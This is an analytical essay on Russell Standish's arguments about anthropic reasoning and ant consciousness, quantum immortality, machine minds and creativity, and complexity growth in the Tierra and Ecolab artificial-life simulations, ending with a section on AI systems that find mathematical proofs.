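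The ecology is less certain than the confidence figures suggest. Standish acknowledges that Siemann and colleagues studied only insects, but he extends their result across ten orders of magnitude in mass. If the true exponent were −1.25 instead of −1.5, the chance of exceeding 10 kg in the nematode case would be about one in 300, and the confidence would fall from 99.7 to about 94 per cent.

Even if some animals are not conscious, the calculation doesn't identify which ones. Ants could be conscious while beetles are not. The paper's title relies on the simpler comparison of ants with people, which Standish had set aside because it depends on classification.

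He also reasons differently about population size. Far more species have small populations than large ones, so a random conscious animal should expect to belong to a rare species. Humans numbered about 6 billion, but a species can survive with about 1,000 members. Standish explains this without concluding that other large animals lack consciousness. He says that anyone born human would naturally be born when humans are numerous, and that our total over the whole life of the species may not be unusual. But if he can take being human as given here, someone who thinks ants are conscious can do the same with body mass, and then weighing more than 10 kg isn't surprising.

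Another difficulty is that Standish counts every animal equally. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, allows that some minds may have more consciousness than others, and weights them accordingly. If small animals had only a hundred-thousandth as much consciousness as a person, their numbers would no longer make it surprising to be a person.

The result also depends on which rule of anthropic reasoning is used, self-sampling or self-indication. Self-sampling treats you as a random observer. Self-indication also treats your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Suppose a world contains 10 people and 990 ants, and that "everyone is conscious" and "only the people are conscious" start out equally likely. A random observer has a 1 per cent chance of being a person if everyone is conscious, and a 100 per cent chance if only the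 people are. Under self-sampling, finding that you are a person therefore favours "only the people" by 100 to 1. Self-indication first weights the hypotheses by their numbers of observers, 1,000 and 10, which favours "everyone" by 100 to 1. The two factors cancel, so finding that you are a person leaves the hypotheses equally likely. The same cancellation removes the Doomsday Argument.

Self-indication also has an unattractive consequence. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, retells Bostrom's story of a philosopher who interrupts scientists debating two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The evidence favours neither, but the philosopher declares the larger universe a trillion times as likely. Burock thinks both rules are attempts to fill in missing information about how the sample was chosen. Suppose a forest contains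 one wolf pack, of either 5 or 10 wolves, and someone has promised to show you a wolf whatever the pack's size. You learn nothing about the pack's size from seeing one. If instead the forest contains both packs and you spot a wolf at random, it probably belongs to the larger one. Nobody knows of a process that selected Standish from all conscious animals, so it is unclear which case his resembles.

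### What counts as a conscious observer

One can also ask why the reference class has to consist of conscious beings, since a computer with no experiences could print out an anthropic argument. Standish replies that only the people reading the printout would give it meaning. In the paper, however, he mentions that the class might include only beings capable of introspection, or even only those that can understand anthropic arguments. He uses the widest class, but says one can also read the paper as being about membership of the class instead of consciousness. On that reading, ants could feel pain and still be outside the class.

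Standish tried to close this gap in a March 2008 message to Dai's mailing list. He argued that information depends on an observer but consciousness can't depend on an outside one, so a conscious process must interpret itself. He takes this to require the capacity for self-awareness. That requirement doesn't follow from his statistics on animal numbers, so someone who thinks feeling pain requires no sense of self could accept them all and still worry about ants.

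In the same exchange, a member named Jason said that human experiences exist whether or not ants have any, and that somebody had to be the rare case. Standish answered that finding yourself in a very rare situation is a reason to look for another explanation. Fourteen years later, in *Is Artificial Life Conscious?*, a thread Resch (2022) started on the list, John Clark asked how Standish could know that he belonged to a class of conscious beings. Standish replied that he knew he was conscious, which put him in the class, whatever else was in it. Resch suggested that repeating an experience might add no weight to it, in which case people might outweigh ants despite their smaller numbers, because they can have many more distinct experiences. Standish answered that one should then expect to be the most complex mind possible, which humans probably aren't. He agreed that his argument was not bulletproof,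 and noted that Google Scholar listed only one citation of the paper.

Other kinds of evidence point the other way. In 2009 a member of Dai's list named Kelly pointed out that ants have neurons that work much like ours, and that changes in human neurons change what people experience. Kelly also cited a study in which researchers injected fish with either morphine or saline and then applied painful heat. Both groups wriggled, but only the fish without morphine were wary afterwards, which suggested more than a reflex. Standish had said he would gladly update his starting probabilities with any such information. In 2024 a coalition of scientists named insects among the animals that may be conscious. Why Evolution Is True's *Scientists call for reexamination of animal consciousness* (2024) reported their statement but criticized it for not really defining consciousness.

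To offset a factor of 10,000, a finding about ants would have to be 10,000 times as likely if they are conscious as if they are not. Studies of behaviour rarely come close to that. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to trust the sampling rule enough to accept such a large factor. Since self-indication reduces the factor to one, and neither rule is clearly right, the paper gives little reason to discount the biological evidence.

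Standish says his result has no bearing on our duties to animals. Whether he is right depends on how consciousness relates to moral status, and *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a 2025 review essay, describes the debate as far from settled. Some philosophers hold that only conscious beings can have moral status, so they would have to disagree with him.

### Quantum immortality

Under the many-worlds interpretation, a person who dies in some branches may survive in others, however unlikely survival was. Nobody experiences being dead, so some people have concluded that everyone's experience must continue indefinitely, an idea called quantum immortality. This idea gives no reason to take risks, because even if many worlds exist, a dangerous act still kills people in the share of them that ordinary probability predicts, and those left behind in those worlds suffer the loss.

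Mallah argues that the idea confuses a proportion with an amount. If a person survives in only half the branches, every remaining copy is a survivor, but the total amount of that person's consciousness has halved. Branches don't influence each other, so the survivors gain nothing from deaths elsewhere. The philosopher David Papineau similarly argued that if a future is valuable because it contains your experiences, one without them must be worth less.

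Mallah also objects that if people were immortal, we should find ourselves very old. The first 80 years would make up only 1 per cent of an 8,000-year life and a zero share of an endless one, yet we all find ourselves within a normal lifespan. Max Tegmark, who had publicised the reasoning behind quantum immortality, agreed that if it were sound he should expect to be "the oldest guy on the planet". He suggested that the reasoning fails because awareness usually fades gradually. Mallah thinks gradual fading is irrelevant, because what matters is that the amount of consciousness in the branches where the person is still fully aware keeps shrinking.

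Standish replies to Mallah's objection about age by distinguishing two kinds of self-sampling. Absolute self-sampling treats your present moment as a random choice from all observer moments, which makes youth surprising in a very long life. Under relative self-sampling, only the moment of birth is a random choice, and each later moment comes from the possible successors of the one before. Everyone who reaches 400 has to be 40 first, so being 40 is no surprise. This reasoning is consistent with his treatment of ants, because nobody has to be an ant before becoming a person. The reply answers the objection about age, but it offers no evidence of immortality and doesn't address Mallah's point about the shrinking amount of consciousness.

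Philosophers still disagree about what follows from rejecting quantum immortality. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that rejecting it has unwelcome consequences for strict physicalists who accept many worlds, among whom it counts Sean Carroll and David Wallace. This argument falls well short of showing that quantum immortality is true. Standish's version depends on the unproven conjecture that every observer moment has at least one successor, which means that no situation can make death certain.

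## Whether machines can have minds and be creative

Standish's defence of immortality lets a person's next moment occur in any suitable successor, including a copy. He can say this because he takes functionalism for granted. A functionalist thinks that a mind depends only on how its parts work together, so a machine that reproduced the workings of a brain closely enough would have the same mind. But Standish rejects computationalism, the stronger view that every conscious being is equivalent to some computer program. He calls it strictly false, though probably a useful approximation. Creative thought, he argues, needs randomness, and a Turing machine has none. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and it always gives the same output for the same input.)

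This objection doesn't rule out thinking machines. A computer wired to a Geiger counter isn't strictly a Turing machine, because no program determines when the next atom will decay. If randomness is all a program lacks, an engineer can easily add it.

Standish uses the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" differently from the philosopher John Searle, who introduced them in 1980, and this can confuse readers of the book. Searle used "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Standish's argument depends on whether every conscious being is equivalent to a program. He thinks the answer is no, but someone who agrees with him can still think that some programs are conscious.

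Functionalism is the larger assumption. Its main rivals hold that consciousness depends on biology, so a computer simulating a brain would model consciousness without being conscious. McClelland (2024) argues in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* that nobody has the evidence to decide between these views. One of his examples is global workspace theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of its systems at once. Experiments on people can support the theory for brains, but they can't show whether broadcasting is enough by itself or works only in a living organism, because all the subjects were alive. McClelland allows cautious conclusions about other animals, but none about sophisticated machines that work on the same principles as current AI. If he is right, Standish's conclusions about machine minds depend on a premise that experiments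 can't yet support.

### Copies and idle machinery

Marchal, unlike Standish, accepts computationalism and draws surprising conclusions from it. Suppose a machine in Brussels scans a woman, destroys her body and sends the data to Washington and Moscow, where other machines rebuild her. If computationalism is true, she survives in both cities. Even if she knows beforehand exactly what the machines will do, she can't predict which city she will see. It would be wrong to predict that she will see both, because each copy sees only one.

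If every copy goes through the same process ten times, there will be 1,024 people, each with a diary listing ten cities. About two thirds of the diaries will list Washington four to six times, and only two will list the same city throughout. Most diaries will therefore look like records of coin tosses, although the process was deterministic. Standish's PROJECTION assumption, which he uses to derive quantum mechanics, relies on the same kind of randomness.

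Marchal then points out that the woman couldn't tell whether the machines had rebuilt her after a long delay or inside a good enough simulation. A single program can run all possible programs by switching between them, one step at a time. It would produce her present state infinitely often, in different surroundings, and what she should expect next would depend on all of these occurrences. Because one could object that no physical computer will ever run this program, Marchal needs to show that a computation can support consciousness without one.

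He published an argument for this in 1988, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin independently published a similar one in 1989. Maudlin imagines an ordinary computer, Klara, running a program that is supposed to be conscious. He also describes a much simpler machine, Olympia, which goes through the same sequence of physical states as Klara did on one particular input. Olympia would do the same thing whatever the input, so it isn't really running the program. To fix this, Maudlin attaches a copy of Klara at every step, ready to take over if the input differs. The combined machine now responds correctly to every input and counts as running the program. On the original input, however, none of the Klaras moves. Jamming the connections to them would stop the machine from counting as running the program, without changing anything that happens on that input.

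Maudlin thinks idle machinery, such as the Klaras in his thought experiment, can't determine whether a machine is conscious. He concludes that if consciousness depends on physical activity, it can't depend on computation alone. Marchal keeps computationalism but gives up the dependence on physical activity, and concludes that no physical computer is needed. Standish uses many worlds to challenge the claim that the Klaras are idle. They run in other branches, where the input is different, so across all the branches the machine Olympia behaves differently with the Klaras than without them. He concludes that the alternatives that don't happen in our branch must be as real as the events that do.

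Standish needs an answer to Maudlin's problem even though he rejects computationalism, because functionalists also define a mind partly by what it would do in other circumstances. But his answer would make Olympia's consciousness here depend on events in other branches, which can't affect anything here. Anyone who thought idle machinery was irrelevant will probably find those events irrelevant too. A critic could also imagine a computer that simulates all the branches deterministically. If a new Olympia replayed that whole simulation, Maudlin's problem would return.

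### Whether his own observer is a computer

Standish denies that minds are programs, but often uses a universal computer as his example of an observer when he explains Occam's razor. These positions are consistent because he treats the computer as only one way of sorting descriptions into meanings, alongside human judgement. Universal computers roughly agree about which worlds are simple because programs for one can be translated into programs for another. Standish can't assume that human minds agree for the same reason. If they aren't equivalent to programs, there may be no such translation between them, which would make Leahy's worry about the choice of measure more serious.

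Standish could avoid much of this problem by limiting what randomness does. In 1956 Karel de Leeuw and colleagues proved that a computer with a fair coin can compute only the functions that an ordinary computer can. A mind could therefore interpret the world by computable rules and use randomness only to come up with ideas. That would make sense of his remark that computationalism is a useful approximation. But Marchal's copies get apparently random experiences from a deterministic process, so a program with copies in many worlds could have the randomness that Standish thinks it lacks. He still has to show that creative thought needs more than this apparent randomness.

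### Why he thinks minds must be self-aware

The simplest worlds are lifeless, so Standish's weighting of worlds, taken alone, implies that an observer should see something like a blank screen. He relies on the anthropic principle to rule out such worlds, but a reader of a string of bits need not appear in it, just as a person could watch a blank screen without being on it. The principle therefore applies only to observers who find themselves within the world they observe. Standish concludes that conscious minds must be aware of themselves, and he finds the same theme of self-observation in Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained*.

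Appearing in a world is different from knowing that one does. A mouse that sees its own paws can't be looking at a blank world, whether or not it has any idea of itself. Standish might only need observers to have bodies in their worlds. He also has to assume that we are typical of conscious observers. Otherwise, many minds without self-awareness could be looking at blank worlds, and we would not be among them.

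Psychologists often test self-awareness with a mirror, a method Standish discusses in chapter 9. In 1970 Gordon Gallup put dye on the faces of anaesthetised chimpanzees. When they woke and saw their reflections, they touched the marks, while monkeys in the same test did not. Few species are known to pass, which fits Standish's view that most animals aren't conscious, but failure is hard to interpret. Some animals rely more on smell than on sight, and others may not care about a spot of dye. Most children fail until they are about 18 months old, yet few people think one-year-olds are unconscious.

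Later results are hard to reconcile with his argument from body mass. In 2015 Marie-Claire and Roger Cammaerts reported that ants in front of a mirror cleaned blue dots off their faces. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, tried to scrape off marks they could see only in a mirror. The ant result needs replication, and critics dispute the fish result. The mirror test is almost useless for machines, since a programmer can make a robot pass by having it check whether the reflection moves when it does.

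Chapter 9 also connects minds with randomness through free will, which Standish treats as a useful kind of unpredictability. In rock, paper, scissors, a player with a fixed pattern loses to anyone who learns it, while a player who chooses at random, with equal odds for each option, breaks even on average against every opponent. Philosophers usually object that a random act is no freer than a predetermined one. The objection is weaker if chance only suggests options and the person's own preferences decide between them. However, a computer program can also play this way, because the player's choices only need to be unpredictable to the opponent, not truly random.

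### Where new complexity comes from

Standish holds that evolution is the only mechanical process that creates complexity. He considers biological evolution entirely mechanical, with no supernatural help, and describes his task as reverse-engineering it. If he succeeded, he would know how to build a creative machine.

Standish argues that an ordinary program can't be creative in this sense because its output is no more complex than the program itself. The first billion digits of π look random, but anyone who knows a short program for printing them can describe them all with that program and the number of digits. He makes an exception for programs that nobody can reverse-engineer. Cryptographers design random number generators whose output looks like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the key. Since Standish defines complexity relative to an observer, that output is complex for someone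 who can't find the program.

Standish applied this reasoning to artificial life in *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*. Most such systems use a pseudo-random number generator, a short program whose output passes statistical tests for randomness, so the complexity of the whole simulation is limited by its starting point. He argued that living things have no such limit because quantum events supply them with new randomness.

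The ceiling does limit the length of the shortest description, but it is too high to explain why artificial evolution stalls. The starting point includes the simulator's code, which takes many thousands of bits to specify. About 50 more bits are enough to pick out one moment and one memory location in a run of the size Standish used. The organisms he measured started with a complexity of only about 350 bits, and the best of their descendants had less than twice that.

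### Measuring evolution in Ecolab and Tierra

Standish wrote Ecolab, a computer model of evolving ecosystems, to study how diversity grows. It is based on the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe predators and prey:

dnᵢ/dt = rᵢnᵢ + nᵢ Σⱼ βᵢⱼnⱼ

Here nᵢ is the population of species i, rᵢ is the rate at which it would grow alone, and βᵢⱼ is the effect that species j has on it. Mutations add new species whose parameters differ slightly from those of their parents, and species with no members left disappear. In 2002 Standish reported that ecosystems with more connections between species could support fewer species, and that the model couldn't stay above this limit for long. Diversity could keep growing only if something, such as a tendency for species to specialise, kept removing connections. Ecolab can't show organisms becoming more complex, because each species is only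 a set of numbers.

Standish used Tierra for this, a system created by the ecologist Tom Ray. Its organisms are small programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processor time. Each position in a program holds one of 32 instructions, so each position carries at most 5 bits. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured complexity by estimating how many different programs behave in the same way. He ran the organisms against each other in pairs to compare their behaviour, and this comparison reduced them to 26 types. He then estimated what fraction of all possible programs belonged to each type. The smaller the fraction, the more complex the type, as in his general formula.

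A cheaper estimate looks at one position at a time:

C = ℓ − Σ log₃₂ nᵢ

In this formula, ℓ is the length of the program and nᵢ is the number of instructions that would work equally well at position i. (Standish defines nᵢ as the number of changes that alter the behaviour, but his values fit the definition given here.) A position adds 1 to the complexity if only one instruction works there, 0.4 if eight work, and nothing if all 32 work, in which case the position is junk.

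The run lasted 6 billion instructions. Tierra gave longer organisms proportionally more processor time, so they weren't at a disadvantage, and the longest grew from 80 to 526 instructions. Complexity did not increase. These four types, with complexity in instructions, give an idea of the pattern:

| Length | First appeared after (millions of instructions) | Estimated complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (the ancestor) | 0 | 70.0 |
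| 155 | 66 | 5.0 |
| 236 | 359 | 63.8 |
| 397 | 3,321 | 34.3 |

None of the other 25 types was more complex than the ancestor, and they had grown longer by adding junk. Standish cautioned that the run wasn't especially long and that complexity might need more time to build up in the junk. The full estimates took nearly eight years of processor time, spread over many machines, while a simpler count of the positions where every change matters took about three hours.

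In the later Tierra study, Standish varied how much processor time longer organisms received. If every organism gets the same amount, one with 160 instructions takes twice as long to copy itself as one with 80, so evolution favours short programs. If processor time is proportional to length, organisms grow until one fills more than half the memory and can't reproduce, which ends the run. He tried 11 settings close to proportional and ran each for up to 10 billion instructions. The best results came when an organism twice as long needed about 3 per cent more time to copy itself. One organism reached nearly twice the ancestor's complexity within the first 50 million instructions, but only simple organisms appeared later in the run.

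Standish ran each setting with both an ordinary pseudo-random generator and HAVEGE, which gathers unpredictable events from inside a computer. HAVEGE produced the most complex organism, but with only one run for each combination, Standish thought the difference was unlikely to be statistically significant. HAVEGE also uses physical randomness to feed a pseudo-random generator, so it isn't a pure test of true randomness. The book describes a further comparison of true random, cryptographic and ordinary pseudo-random numbers, which found no real difference. That result gives no experimental support to the claim that creativity needs true randomness, though it doesn't refute his view about unlimited complexity, since none of the runs came near the ceiling.

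The environment may matter more. Chris Adami's group built Avida, a system inspired by Tierra, and rewarded its organisms with extra processor time for doing arithmetic. The organisms became more complex. Ray tried to let Tierra's organisms live on the internet, hoping the richer surroundings would set off a burst of evolution, but complexity didn't grow. Standish also suspected that he was measuring the wrong thing. He noted that individual organisms on Earth had changed little in complexity for the first 2 billion years of life, and that more recent growth was clearest in ecosystems. Around 2010 he compared real food webs with shuffled versions of them and found that the real ones were more complex. Food webs from Tierra and Ecolab differed little from their shuffled versions.

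Anthropic reasoning offers another explanation for why nature succeeded where these programs failed. Standish pointed out that we had to find a history of increasing complexity on Earth, because otherwise we wouldn't be here to look. Earth's history is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that evolution reliably creates complexity. Intelligent life could be extremely rare, and most planets could resemble a failed Tierra run. If so, it might take a vast number of simulations to produce much complexity, and Standish suggested running them on quantum computers.

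### Machines that find proofs

In 2006 Standish wrote that no creative machine existed. That is no longer true of mathematics, at least in the ordinary sense of "creative". OpenAI (October 2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In December, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (December 2026) reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an internal Anthropic model settled that decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces by building a counterexample. A formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

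Standish could reply that these systems learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so much of the complexity came from outside. That is also true of human mathematicians, though. He could add that developers often train such models by letting them make many attempts and reinforcing the successful ones, which resembles evolution. But if all trial and error counts as evolution, the claim that only evolution creates complexity becomes very hard to test.

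Mathematics also shows a problem with judging creativity by the length of a program. The usual axioms fit on a page, and a short program could list every proof that follows from them. Given the statement of a theorem, that program would eventually find its shortest proof, so the proof adds almost no complexity. By this standard, human mathematicians don't create anything either. A proof is valuable because the search would take far too long. Standish's treatment of the tide table accounts for this better, because he allows something to be complex for a person who lacks the time to work it out. But then a deterministic program could be creative for us, and he would lose his main reason for rejecting computationalism.

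None of this settles whether the machines are conscious. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing whether its author experienced anything. Biological evolution, which Standish uses as his model of creativity, produced eyes and brains without having a mind.
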